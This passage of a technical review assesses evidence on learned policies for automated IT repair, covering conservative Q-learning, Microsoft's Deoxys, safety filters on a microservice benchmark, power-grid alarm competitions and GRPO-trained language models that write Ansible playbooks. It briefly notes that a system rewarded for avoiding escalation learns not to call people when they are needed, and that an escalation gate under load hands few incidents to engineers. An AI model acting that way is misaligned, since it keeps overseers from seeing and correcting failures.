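Weighting also becomes unreliable over a sequence of repairs, because the weights multiply. A sequence of three repairs that each had a propensity of 0.1 gets a weight of 1,000. Many programs for sequential problems instead use Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimate in the next state.

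With records alone, that highest estimate often belongs to an action that has little data and looks good by chance. A learner on a live system would try the action and discover the mistake, but one limited to records can't, and it passes the error back to its estimates for earlier states.

*Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty against such optimism. Training minimizes

½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)],

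where E is the average over the recorded states and actions, the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term fits the estimates to the recorded results. The second lowers the estimates for all actions, especially the highest, and raises the estimate for the action that the old rules took.

We can apply this to the 800 mild incidents, with a reward of 1 for a repair that works and 0 for one that fails. The recorded success rates are 0.95 for rebooting and 0.975 for replacement. With α = 0.05, the learned values are about 0.97 for rebooting and 0.80 for replacement, so the learner keeps rebooting servers in mild incidents. That may be sensible, since the records contain only 80 replacements in mild incidents, and it could be luck that only two failed. In severe incidents the learner chooses replacement, so in both kinds of incident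 its choice is the one the old rules usually made.

The learner avoids actions that the old rules never took, because nothing in the records offsets the penalty. This protects the system from an untested repair but leaves open whether the repair would have worked. The penalty also doesn't correct for unrecorded causes, because a repair can be common in the log and have good results because it was used on easy cases.

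Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe a simpler safeguard at Google. One part of their model predicts how likely technicians are to make each repair, given the test results (the repair's propensity). Another predicts whether the repair would let the machine pass its next test. When the system chooses by predicted success, it considers only repairs whose propensity is above a threshold. Success estimates for rare repairs can be far too high, partly because the logs sometimes record the wrong repair. An unusual repair could also damage the hardware, for example if a technician swapped a high-voltage component without turning off the power.

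Another way to deal with missing sequences is to fit a model of the faults and calculate what the sequences would do. Shani and Meek tried this with a POMDP, after Zhu and Yuan (2007) had applied reinforcement learning to the recovery of failed systems in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery*. Shani and Meek logged 10,000 to 50,000 sessions of their simulated repair ladder, then fitted the POMDP without giving the program the actual fault in any session. Their method alternates between estimating the probable faults from the current model and adjusting the model to fit those faults better. They recommend assuming that a repair can't cure a particular fault if no session showed it doing so.

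The resulting policies cost 20 to 37 percent less than the ladder. With four faults and four error messages, the average cost was 141.5, slightly above the 136.8 for the policy that used the true fault labels. The table gives the results for the largest problem, with eight faults and eight messages.

| Policy | Average cost per incident |
|---|---|
| Original ladder | 28,978 |
| POMDP fitted to the ladder's logs | 18,303 |
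| Cheapest recorded action after the same full history | 54,585 |
| Cheapest recorded action after the same last three steps | 26,808 |

The third policy used the same logs as the POMDP and cost nearly twice as much as the ladder. It relied on the average cost that followed each complete history of messages and repairs, but many of the histories it encountered had never occurred under the ladder. A version that looked back only three steps could use more of the records, but it barely improved on the ladder. The POMDP did better because it could use what it learned about a repair in one sequence to predict that repair's effect in another.

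Shani and Meek also propose a check for operators to run before deploying such a policy. Operators run the old ladder inside the fitted model and compare its cost there with its cost in the logs. In their simulations the two differed by at most about 3 percent. But this check tests the model mainly on sequences that the ladder produced. In the largest problem, the model's estimate of the ladder's cost was off by less than 1 percent, while its estimate for the new policy was 7 percent too low.

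The gap could be larger on a real system, because the simulator followed the model's assumptions. For example, a stronger repair was always at least as likely to cure a fault as a weaker one. Luo (2011), in *Cost-Based Automatic Recovery Policy in Data Centers*, objects that this may not hold in a system with many kinds of repair, since some cure different faults. Stronger repairs also don't always take longer. Luo points out that reimaging a virtual machine can be as quick as rebooting it.

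### Replaying two years of memory errors

If an action can't affect later failures, researchers can replay a log with different decisions and calculate the result of each one. Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, using two years of logs from MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona with 3,056 nodes. When a node's memory has an error that the hardware can't correct, the job running there stops and loses all work since its last save. After each warning or other logged event, their program decides whether to protect the job, for instance by saving its progress.

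Saving a job doesn't change when the memory will fail, so the log remains valid whatever the program decides, and confounding isn't a problem. The same isn't true of a reboot or a reimage, which can change what fails next.

Boixaderas and colleagues assumed that each protective action takes one node two minutes. They trained a neural network by Q-learning on the earlier part of the log and tested it on the part that followed, and repeated this for six successive periods. The table shows the computing time lost over the two years, including the time spent on protection. (A node-hour is one node working for one hour.)

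| Policy | Node-hours lost |
|---|---|
| Never protect the job | 74,035 |
| Protect it after every logged event | 39,769 |
| Earlier error predictor, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight | 35,543 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33,843 |
| Perfect foresight, acting only after logged events | 31,129 |

Reinforcement learning cut the loss by 54 percent, but protecting the job after every event, which requires no learning, cut it by 46 percent. The earlier predictor protected jobs in the day before 40 of the 67 errors that mattered, while the learned policy did so before only 26. The learned policy still lost less time because its decisions took into account how much work each job stood to lose, and it acted less than half as often as the predictor. Multiplying the predictor's output by the potential loss made the result slightly worse. The output rose with the risk of an error but was not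 a reliable probability.

The learned policy's advantage of 1,700 node-hours over the earlier predictor is less certain than its large saving over doing nothing. Only 67 errors counted, out of 259,270 events, and the largest potential loss in the training data was 32,000 node-hours, so one such error at the wrong moment could outweigh the difference. The learned policy was the best realistic one in four of the six periods and within 1.2 percent of the earlier predictor in the other two, which is some reassurance. The predictor also benefited from using its best threshold, since a setting just 2 percent away would have raised its loss to 38,645 node-hours.

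The jobs in the replay came from the machine's successor, MareNostrum 4, because Boixaderas and colleagues could not get error and job logs from the same system and period. The replay leaves out any extra strain that some kinds of job may put on the memory. It also assumes that every protective action works, since nobody carried out any of these actions on the supercomputer.

### From the log to a live test

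Microsoft put a policy learned from repair records into production with *Deoxys*. When a node stops responding, the system either reboots it or redeploys its virtual machines to another node. Its first training set was a month of records covering 20,218 incidents handled under the old rule. Each record contains the diagnostic signals, the action and the average downtime of the virtual machines on that node.

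A node's true condition affects its downtime, but logs record that condition only partly. According to *Deoxys*, the old rule chose each action based only on the recorded signals and some randomness. The true condition could therefore influence the choice only through those signals, so correcting for them is enough when comparing the actions' effects on downtime.

The correction uses *double machine learning*. One model predicts the downtime Y from the signals X, and a second predicts the action A, coded as 0 for a reboot and 1 for a redeployment. A third model then estimates the effect θ(X) of redeploying instead of rebooting, from what the first two failed to predict:

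Y − Ŷ = θ(X)(A − Â) + ε,

where Ŷ and Â are the predictions and ε is noise.

The 200 severe incidents from the earlier example show why this works. The action is 1 for replacement and 0 for a reboot, and the outcome is failure. The overall failure rate is 23 percent and the chance of replacement is 90 percent, and these are the predictions for every server. The rebooted servers failed 27 points more often than predicted, and their action was 0.9 below the prediction. The replaced servers failed 3 points less often than predicted, and their action was 0.1 above the prediction. Dividing 27 by 0.9, or 3 by 0.1, shows that replacement lowers the failure rate by 30 points, which is the true difference between 50 percent after a reboot and 20 percent after replacement.

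In the raw records of *Deoxys*, redeployment generally led to shorter downtime. After the correction, the model would have changed about a third of the old rule's choices. Changes from redeploying to rebooting outnumbered the reverse by more than three to one. A reboot is quicker when the alarm is false, but it can leave the virtual machines down for much longer if the node is broken.

The third model is a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that gives a confidence interval for each estimate. *Deoxys* falls back on the old rule if the expected difference between the two actions is close to zero and the interval is wide, which happens in about 2.3 percent of cases. In a separate live test, the fallback reduced virtual machine interruptions by 18.1 percent and left downtime about the same. That is a large effect for so few cases. The old rule may have been better at avoiding interruptions,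 which the model wasn't trained to minimize.

The model doesn't use the sequence of earlier repairs, so another safeguard covers repeated failures. If a node has become unhealthy more than ten times in ten days, the system redeploys its virtual machines whatever the model recommends, takes the node out of use and refers it to a person to investigate.

The main live test ran in 23 regions of Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Microsoft randomly assigned nodes to the old rule or the new system and kept each node in the same group, since one repair can affect the node's next failure. There were 845 incidents under the old rule and 802 under the new system. According to *Deoxys*, average virtual machine downtime was 53 percent lower with the new system, and the interruption rate was 49.5 percent lower. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than any estimate from the records. The result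 applies only to nodes that had no clear diagnosis and didn't recover before a time limit, which made up 55 percent of cases.

Part of the 53 percent reduction in downtime came from the weakness of the old rule, rather than from choosing the right action for each incident. Microsoft also set aside a small group of nodes that it always redeployed, and the new system's average downtime was 24 percent lower than theirs. Since the new system had 0.47 times the old rule's downtime and 0.76 times that of constant redeployment, always redeploying would have cut the old rule's downtime by about 38 percent (0.47/0.76 ≈ 0.62). This estimate is rough because it rests on 106 incidents. Constant redeployment also needs many more spare nodes.

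Wen and colleagues also ran a randomized live test against a system with many hundreds of hand-written rules. Average repair time fell by 16.1 percent on machines with Google's own AI chips, with a standard error of 2.6 points. It fell by 18.3 percent on machines with Nvidia H100 chips, but with a standard error of 7.6 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 3 to 33 percent. The version tested predicted faulty components from examples that experts had labelled, then followed a fixed repair plan for each type of component. It didn't choose repairs by their past success, so the test supports learning to diagnose faults but not learning from the outcomes of repairs.

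### Harm that the records miss

We can't judge the risk of a rare disaster from an average such as a 53 percent cut in downtime. If a repair does serious harm 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 trials without harm rule out only rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An operator who carried out that repair 10,000 times a year could still cause about 100 serious incidents annually.

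For larger samples, the upper limit on the true rate of harm after n harmless trials is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 harmless trials to bring the limit down to 0.1 percent. Even if none of the 802 incidents in the live test of *Deoxys* had ended in serious harm, the true rate could be nearly 0.4 percent. The limits are much higher for unusual combinations of fault and repair. In the example of 1,000 incidents, only 20 servers with severe faults were rebooted, and even if none of them had lost data, the true rate of data loss could be as high as 14 percent. Trials that share a cause provide less evidence. For example, 300 reboots of the same software version don't show whether rebooting the next version is safe.

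Many harmful repairs are also not labelled as harmful. Suppose a reboot corrupts part of a database. The server starts, the watchdog reports OK and the log records a success. Two hours later users complain, and an engineer spends three hours restoring the data under a separate ticket. If this happens after one in 50 reboots and a reboot takes ten minutes, the average is 13.6 minutes of work per reboot. A learner trained only on the repair log will use ten.

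Labels can hide harm even when the log records that a repair failed. In the historical data of Wen and colleagues, each repair gets a 1 if the machine passes its next test and a 0 if it doesn't. A repair that changed nothing and one that broke another component both get a 0. If a technician then fixes everything, the technician's repair gets a 1. Shani and Meek treat every session as ending with a healthy machine, because a technician repairs or replaces any machine the software marks as dead. This assumption is reasonable for a model that assigns a large penalty to using a technician, but it doesn't show whether an earlier repair made the technician's work necessary.

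People can also remove a danger before it appears in the log. During the two years of the supercomputer study, administrators retired 51 memory modules early, most of which had no logged errors. Nobody could know which of them would have failed, so Boixaderas and colleagues left out the events that preceded a retirement. That was probably the best they could do, but 51 retirements is a lot compared with 67 recorded errors, and the modules that worried the administrators may well have been the most dangerous.

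Operators can recover some of this information by linking each repair to later tickets and manual work on the same service. The original fault might have required some of that work anyway, so not all of it should count against the repair. Someone who understands the incident has to decide whether the repair caused the damage, and rare harms are few enough for people to review individually.

A learner also has to keep those cases. *Deoxys* retrains every week on incidents from the past month, to keep up with changes in software and workload. If a system kept only its latest month of records, most of its training sets would miss a harm that occurred once a year. Even when the case is in the data, ordinary training may hardly use it. Boixaderas and colleagues therefore trained their program more often on the cases it predicted worst. This helped it learn from 67 errors among a quarter of a million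 events, but the method only works for harms that someone has recorded.

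## Evidence from test systems: policies that choose from a list of repairs

On a test system, researchers can try repairs that no operator would risk on a live service, resetting the system after each one. This lets them observe the outcomes of repairs that the old rules never chose, which are missing from repair records. However, they have to create the faults themselves and sometimes simulate the operators as well.

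### A train-booking service with eleven kinds of fault

The experiments in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* used Train Ticket, a benchmark application with 41 small services, running on a cluster of three machines. The tool Chaos Mesh injected each fault into a single service. The 11 types of fault included overloaded processors, lost network packets and a wrong clock.

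The system could choose from 12 repairs, four to six of which suited any given fault. It could also escalate, wait for more evidence or do nothing. The researchers ran each action in its own copy of the application and then reset the copy. A repair counted as resolving the incident if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds. Otherwise, it counted as a partial repair or a false remediation.

The records contain 8,320 decisions that a simulated operator made across 1,664 injected incidents. The operator usually picked a repair that suited the fault but picked at random a quarter of the time, which should give every plausible repair some examples. Real logs seldom have this much variety, so the method had better data here than most real operators could give it. The researchers used 70 percent of the records for training, 15 percent for tuning and 15 percent for the final test.

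For each incident, the system estimates every repair's blast radius (from the dependencies between services), irreversibility and uncertainty (the disagreement among five predictors). It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on one of these. It then ranks the rest by a weighted average of success in the eight most similar past incidents (60 percent) and a value from conservative Q-learning (40 percent). Finally, the escalation gate determines whether the system carries out the top-ranked repair.

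In the payment-service incident, these steps ruled out a restart because its irreversibility of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. Both the runbook and ordinary conservative Q-learning selected that restart, which had a blast radius of 0.52 and an uncertainty of 0.38. Draining the service's connections had a blast radius of 0.21, an irreversibility of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.31, and its value exceeded the 0.38 that the gate assigned to escalation. According to the paper, the restart could have affected six other services. But the paper doesn't report the result of a restart in a copy of the application, so the case shows how the filter works but not whether the restart would have been harmful.

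The table gives the main results. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the false remediation rate is a fraction of all decisions.

| Method | Resolved | False remediation rate | Escalated | Failures per executed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4% |
| Imitation of the operator | 75.8% | 18.0% | 1.4% | 18.3% |
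| Conservative Q-learning | 77.8% | 13.8% | 49.5% | 27.3% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Constrained MDP with a single cost | 77.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.2% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |
| Full system, risks merged into one score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Full system, no risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Full system, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 22.1% |

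### Checking the headline figures

The paper claims 39 percent fewer false remediations than the runbook and an incident resolution rate 2.5 percentage points higher. Both figures and the safety limit need to be interpreted with some care.

With the limit on false remediations set at 10 percent, the system's rate was 11.2 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, it was 7.8 percent. The rate stayed under the limit only at 20 percent, the loosest setting with a published result, where it was 16.2 percent. Lower limits produced lower rates, but an operator who needs a rate of 5 percent can't get it by setting the limit to 5 percent. The paper calls the limit a hard requirement, although its theoretical bound allows for estimation errors. The system may exceed the limit because the training algorithm, as printed, adjusts the penalty according to the old operator's failures instead of the new policy's.

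The paper also does not define the denominator of the false remediation rate. In the constrained MDP, the limit applies to the expected cost over all decisions, and escalation has zero cost, which suggests that the rate is a fraction of all decisions. The full system escalated 36.5 percent of them, so it executed repairs in at most 63.5 percent. If it executed repairs in all of those, its failure rate per executed repair would be 0.112/0.635, or 17.6 percent, slightly below the runbook's 18.3 percent. A runbook that escalated 36.5 percent of incidents at random would have had a false remediation rate of 11.6 percent, close to the full system's 11.2 percent, so on this reading nearly all of the improvement comes from executing fewer repairs.

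If the rate instead counts only executed repairs, the improvement over the runbook is large, though the system may have escalated the harder incidents. When the researchers made constrained policy optimization escalate 34.3 percent of decisions instead of 28.4 percent, its rate rose from 13.2 to 13.8 percent. Escalating more decisions should lower a rate that counts every decision. But the rise is no bigger than the usual variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that the rate counts executed repairs alone.

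"Resolved" includes incidents that an engineer fixed after an escalation. Even on the more generous reading, the system's own repairs resolved at most 56.4 percent of incidents (0.635 × 0.888). The other 22.2 points must be mostly incidents that engineers resolved, though some may have cleared up while the system waited. The runbook resolved 76.1 percent without help. It would resolve more incidents than the full system if it escalated at random at the same rate and engineers resolved more than 83 percent of the incidents they received.

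Recovery times have a similar problem. The average was 126 for the full system and 138 for the runbook, presumably in seconds. If the 126 includes escalated incidents, engineers must have resolved them in under six minutes on average, even if automatic repairs took no time (126/0.365 = 345 seconds). If it excludes them, the comparison is between only the incidents that the system didn't escalate and all the incidents that the runbook was used on.

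The paper's best evidence is a second comparison, in which the researchers tuned each method to escalate about 34 percent of decisions.

| Method | Resolved | False remediation rate | Failures per executed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 76.2% | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 77.1% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| Constrained MDP with a single cost | 76.6% | 14.5% | 21.9% |
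| Full system, fixed escalation threshold | 76.8% | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| Full system | 78.4% | 11.4% | 17.4% |

Here the full system has the lowest failure rate whichever way we count, so it chooses better than the other learned methods when all get the same amount of help. Because the comparison leaves out the runbook and the version with a single risk score, it doesn't show that learning works better than rules, or that three separate risk limits work better than one.

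The researchers also replaced some of the diagnoses with random ones. With 10 percent replaced, the full system resolved 77.1 percent of incidents and had a false remediation rate of 12.8 percent, compared with 74.2 and 20.6 percent for the runbook. With 30 percent replaced, the full system's figures were 74.8 and 15.1 percent. The full system therefore doesn't need perfect diagnoses to outperform the runbook.

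### Three calls in a hundred

The gate makes the system escalate less when engineers are busy. As on-call load rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of decisions escalated fell from 27.8 to 2.8 percent in the full system and from 37.1 to 7.2 percent in the version with a fixed threshold. The paper says that the fixed version "barely scales down", but its escalation rate fell by four-fifths, so most of the drop in the full system must have some cause other than the learned gate.

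Suppose a bad configuration change causes 200 incidents while the load is 0.8. At an escalation rate of 2.8 percent, the system would pass about six of them to engineers and handle the other 194 itself. If 17.6 percent of its repairs failed, which may have been the average in the tests, about 34 would fail. If the shared cause made half of them fail, there would be 97 failures, and the engineers would have only six incidents to spot the pattern from. The limits on individual repairs would help only if each repair looked risky on its own. The paper describes no cap on the number of repairs under way at once, a safeguard that Autopilot and Facebook use against this kind of mistake.

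None of the experiments tested such an incident, because each fault affected one service. The low escalation rate at high load therefore measures how many calls the gate avoids, but an operator can learn little from it about whether avoiding them is safe.

### A data-pipeline system that matched its rules

A simpler system allows a direct comparison between learning and hand-written rules. *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures* (Benzon, 2026) describes software that responds to failures in extract, transform, load (ETL) jobs, which move data from its sources into a database or report. These jobs often fail because a source is late or the format of its data has changed.

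Fixed rules identify the problem and summarize it in five features: the type of failure, the risk level, the number of retries so far, how much the data's structure has changed, and the data's quality. For each situation, a table holds a learned value for each of six actions: retry the job, convert the data to the expected format, roll back, quarantine the output, escalate, or only log the event. The system uses tabular Q-learning, but each incident involves only one decision, so in practice this is a bandit problem with a separate table row for each situation.

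A separate safety layer checks the chosen action. It escalates high-risk and unknown cases to people, along with any critical problem that the policy proposes only to log. Because the layer is outside the learned policy, retraining can't weaken it. The system checks the action again when it tries to carry it out. In one demonstration, the policy chose to convert a date format and the safety layer allowed it, but the software had no automatic conversion for that case. The system recorded both the proposal and the missing conversion, and sent the case for manual review. If it had recorded only the proposal, a policy later trained on the log could learn that the conversion had worked.

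The system resolved 74.63 percent of synthetic incidents across 30 runs. The learned policy did no better than an equivalent set of fixed rules, with a difference in success rate of 0 ± 0.19 percentage points. The rules' success rate was 15.63 percentage points higher than that of random choice. Benzon concludes that the reliability came mainly from the system's structure, sensible decision logic and the safety layer. It isn't surprising that the rules did as well as the learned policy, because with so few situations a person can work out a good action for each one. Learning might help more if the best action depended on details that nobody had time to write rules for, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

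The system also avoided escalation in 88.63 percent of cases. This figure includes cases where its action failed, and the experiment doesn't explicitly apply the safety layer. In a separate comparison, turning the layer on lowered the share of incidents handled without a person by about 15 percentage points. Benzon regards this drop as intended, and warns that a system rewarded for avoiding escalation would learn not to escalate even when a person is needed.

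Benzon reports a 99.85 percent cut in recovery time, from 216,000 seconds to about 5.24 minutes. The 216,000 seconds is based on an assumption, not a measurement, that manual recovery takes 2.5 working days, including queues and approvals. The code converts this to 60 hours by counting 24 hours per day; with eight-hour days, it would be 20 hours. The 5.24 minutes is an average over resolved incidents only. If the unresolved quarter of incidents still took 60 hours each, the average over all incidents would be about 15 hours, and the cut would be roughly 75 percent.

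### Warning a grid operator in time

Both of those studies represent the person who receives an escalation in very little detail. A series of competitions on simulated power grids tested more closely whether a program can warn people early enough to be useful, without warning them too often. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, started the series in 2019. The programs keep power flowing by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations or changing how much each generator produces. If a line stays overloaded, it disconnects, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout.

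*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, which let programs send alarms to the human operator. Each alarm uses one unit of an "attention budget". The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three, so a program can send three alarms in a row but must then wait. No real operator took part, and the alarms affected only the score.

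A program scored 100 alarm points for a week without a blackout and −200 for a blackout without a valid alarm. A valid alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. The paper prints a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of the ideal, but the scores it lists fit a curve:

score = 100 × F × [1 − ((m − 35)/25)²],

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm named the right one of three areas and about 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 20 minutes ahead in the wrong area therefore scored 42.7. Alarm points made up 30 percent of the final score, and operating costs the other 70 percent.

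The top two programs each got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In six of the other seven blackouts, the alarm came too late to be valid, ten minutes beforehand and often just after a simulated attack had cut an important line. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right area, whereas guessing would have got about three right.

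Most alarms did not precede a blackout. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78, or roughly 80 and 105 in total. Some of these probably marked real dangers that the programs then dealt with, but each would still have interrupted someone.

The winner searched sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more quickly, and 10 percent of the time it had less than one unit of its budget left, too little to send an alarm, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner. A repair system could likewise call an engineer when its planner finds no repair that works, instead of whenever a symptom looks serious.

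Marot and colleagues also found that better programs can be harder to supervise. They tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is down and another is overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when the program took no action, but in only 10 when the program simulated and carried out repairs. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised the figures to 21 and 13. A capable program fixes the obvious problems, so a rule that responds to them wastes its alarm budget, and the remaining failures are harder to predict than those of a program that does nothing. An operator who improves a repair policy should therefore retest its escalation rule.

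In the 2023 edition, according to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), programs instead had to raise an alert if they expected that they could not cope with a line failure in the next hour. A perfect program would never raise one. When to raise an alert is hard to learn from rewards. According to the documentation of Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competitions, the alert reward is zero except after an attack on a line or a blackout, and it usually arrives some time after the alert.

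| 2023 entry | Total | Operation | Renewable energy | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second entry | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third entry | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The totals are consistent with weights of 60, 15 and 25 percent. Artelys' better alerts were therefore worth about three points, more than its lead over the second entry. The white paper ranks Artelys first on the private leaderboard, but *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists another team as the winner and Artelys as second.

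Alerts remained a weak point in a later test of another system from that competition. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* reports that three versions scored 35 to 45 on alerts and survived 135 to 150 of 208 simulated weeks. The scoring changed between 2021 and 2023, so the rise in the winning score from 52 to 61 is not evidence of progress. *RL2Grid* (2025) also points out that every competition used different time series, which makes comparisons difficult.

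### Ranking repairs without learning from outcomes

A system that can calculate what each repair would do may not need to learn from past repairs. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to faulty links and switches in data centres. Replacing a faulty link can take days, so operators first try to limit the harm, for example by turning the link off and sending its traffic another way.

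Disabling a faulty link can slow connections more than leaving it on. In one of the paper's examples, a link corrupts about one packet in 100,000, and the cloud provider's guidelines call for disabling it as long as enough other links work. The remaining links then become congested, and the slowest 1 percent of connections get at most 3.6 megabits per second, compared with 14.2 if the faulty link stays on. If the operators disable it anyway and a second link then breaks completely, the best response is to turn the first link back on, which a policy that only tries ever stronger repairs would never do.

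The SWARM system needs the location and type of the fault, a list of possible responses and statistics on normal traffic. It generates 32 random traffic patterns and 1,000 possible routings for each. For every response, it then estimates how fast connections would run and how long short transfers would take. It ranks the responses by the measure the operator considers most important. For a network of 16,000 servers, this takes up to five minutes.

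Namyar and colleagues tested SWARM mostly on an emulated network with traffic and link speeds reduced 120-fold. When two links corrupted packets, SWARM's choice made the slowest transfers at most 0.1 percent slower than the best possible response would. The closest rival's worst choice made them 79.3 percent slower. The paper describes this as a 793-fold improvement, but the ratio is large mainly because it divides by 0.1. In these tests, SWARM took no action on the new fault more than 35 percent of the time. In harder cases, where the switch serving a rack of servers also dropped packets, SWARM's worst result was 28.9 percent worse than the best possible, compared with 57 percent for the best version of the provider's guidelines.

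SWARM can evaluate combinations of responses that nobody has tried. Repair records can't be used to evaluate these combinations, and trying them on a live network would be risky. SWARM also judges "do nothing" by the same measure as every other response. In the tests it beat simple rules and cruder estimates, but none of the methods it was compared with used reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether it would beat a learned policy.

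The approach works because engineers understand fairly well how traffic shares a network. No similar calculation can show whether a restart will fix a hung program. SWARM also does not account for temporary harm, such as the packets that a switch drops while it reboots, and it depends on an outside source to identify the type of fault correctly. Namyar and colleagues report results on physical equipment for one pattern of failures, in a network of about 30 servers.

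### What injected faults cannot show

The tests mostly leave out large failures with a shared cause. On Train Ticket, each fault hit one service. The simulated attacks on the power grid cut one line at a time, always one of the same ten. The SWARM tests had two or three faulty components at once, but the rest of the network worked. Injecting a bad configuration into every service at once would test an escalation gate much better than hundreds more single faults.

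The faults in the final test are also usually of the same types as those in training. According to *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, an unfamiliar fault makes the five predictors disagree, which leads the system to escalate. The paper gives no figures for this. Training on ten types of fault and testing on the eleventh would provide some, but not for faults that nobody had anticipated.

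An injected fault can also respond to repairs differently from a real one. Suppose the injection tool overloads a service by running an extra program beside it. Restarting the service kills the extra program, the measurements recover within 60 seconds and the repair counts as a success. A real overload caused by a badly written database query would return as soon as users sent that query again. Resetting the application after every action also hides harm. If a restart corrupts a few records without affecting speed or error rates, the reset deletes the evidence, and the damage doesn't affect any later decision.

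Even if a test measures the success rate for each fault accurately, the overall rate may differ in production, because the researchers decide how often each fault occurs. Suppose a policy resolves 95 percent of crashed services and 50 percent of network faults. It would resolve 72.5 percent of faults in a test with equal numbers of each, but 90.5 percent in a data centre where nine in ten faults are crashes, and 54.5 percent where nine in ten are network faults. An operator who knew the success rate for each type of fault could correct for this, but the Train Ticket results are averages over all 11 types. More test runs would not help, because they only make the average more precise for the researchers' mix of faults, which may be far from the operator's own.

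## Evidence from test systems: language models trained to write repairs

The learned policies for Train Ticket and the data pipeline chose from short lists of repairs. A language model can write the repair itself, as a command or a script. It can correct a wrong port number or undo a configuration change without anyone listing those repairs in advance, but it can also write a command that deletes a database.

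### From a list to a script

Operators often store repairs as playbooks, which are written series of tasks that a tool called Ansible carries out on specified machines. *E2E-REME* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a playbook that measures processor use and, if it is above 80 percent, sets the number of copies of a service to four. This is sensible if the service has one copy, but if it already has six, the playbook shuts two down during an overload.

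There are too many possible repairs for a table of learned values to cover. If each step of a script applies one of 50 commands to one of 40 services, there are 2,000 possible steps and about 3 × 10¹⁶ scripts of five steps. The risk filter in the Train Ticket experiments also relied on records of how easily operators had undone each repair, and a script that nobody has run has no such record.

The policy is therefore the language model. It assigns a probability to each piece of a script given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole script. Reinforcement learning makes scripts that earned a high reward more likely.

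### Three stages of training

E2E-REME starts from Qwen3-8B, a small language model with open weights. For each incident, the model receives the name of the faulty service and the type of fault. It can query the running system before it writes a playbook, which another program then executes. If the repair fails a check, the model can revise the playbook and retry once.

The first stage trains E2E-REME on expert examples from another language model, the "teacher", which attempts repairs on a benchmark from *MicroRemed* (2025), by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues. When an attempt succeeds, E2E-REME learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and playbook. Training raises the probability of the teacher's text, without using a numerical reward. This teaches the small model to query the system and write valid playbooks.

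In the second stage, the model attempts repairs on the benchmark itself and receives the reward

R = success + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × execution + 0.5 × brevity − 2 × unsafe.

Success is 1 if the repair passes the benchmark's check and 0 otherwise. The next two terms reward a well-formed playbook and tasks that run without errors. The brevity term rewards short reasoning when the repair succeeds. The penalty applies to any playbook with an unsafe operation, even if the repair works.

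The training method is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same incident, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The loss is

−Σ log π(aᵢ | f) × (Rᵢ − R̄),

where f is the incident, aᵢ is attempt i, π is the probability that the model assigns to it, and R̄ is the average reward of the group. Minimizing the loss makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The table shows an invented group of four, assuming that each component of the reward runs from 0 to 1.

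| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Works, with short reasoning | 1.6 | +0.95 |
| Works, with long reasoning | 1.2 | +0.55 |
| Valid playbook that doesn't work | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Works, with short reasoning, but uses an unsafe command | −0.4 | −1.05 |

Comparing attempts at the same incident avoids the confounding that affects repair records, because a hard incident lowers every reward in its group. But if every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight attempts, a model that repairs 2 percent of incidents would have at least one success in 15 percent of groups, compared with 87 percent of groups for a model that repairs 22.5 percent. The first stage can therefore be useful even if it raises accuracy only slightly.

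GRPO also gives every part of a playbook the same credit. If a playbook fixes the fault and needlessly restarts a database, training reinforces both steps.

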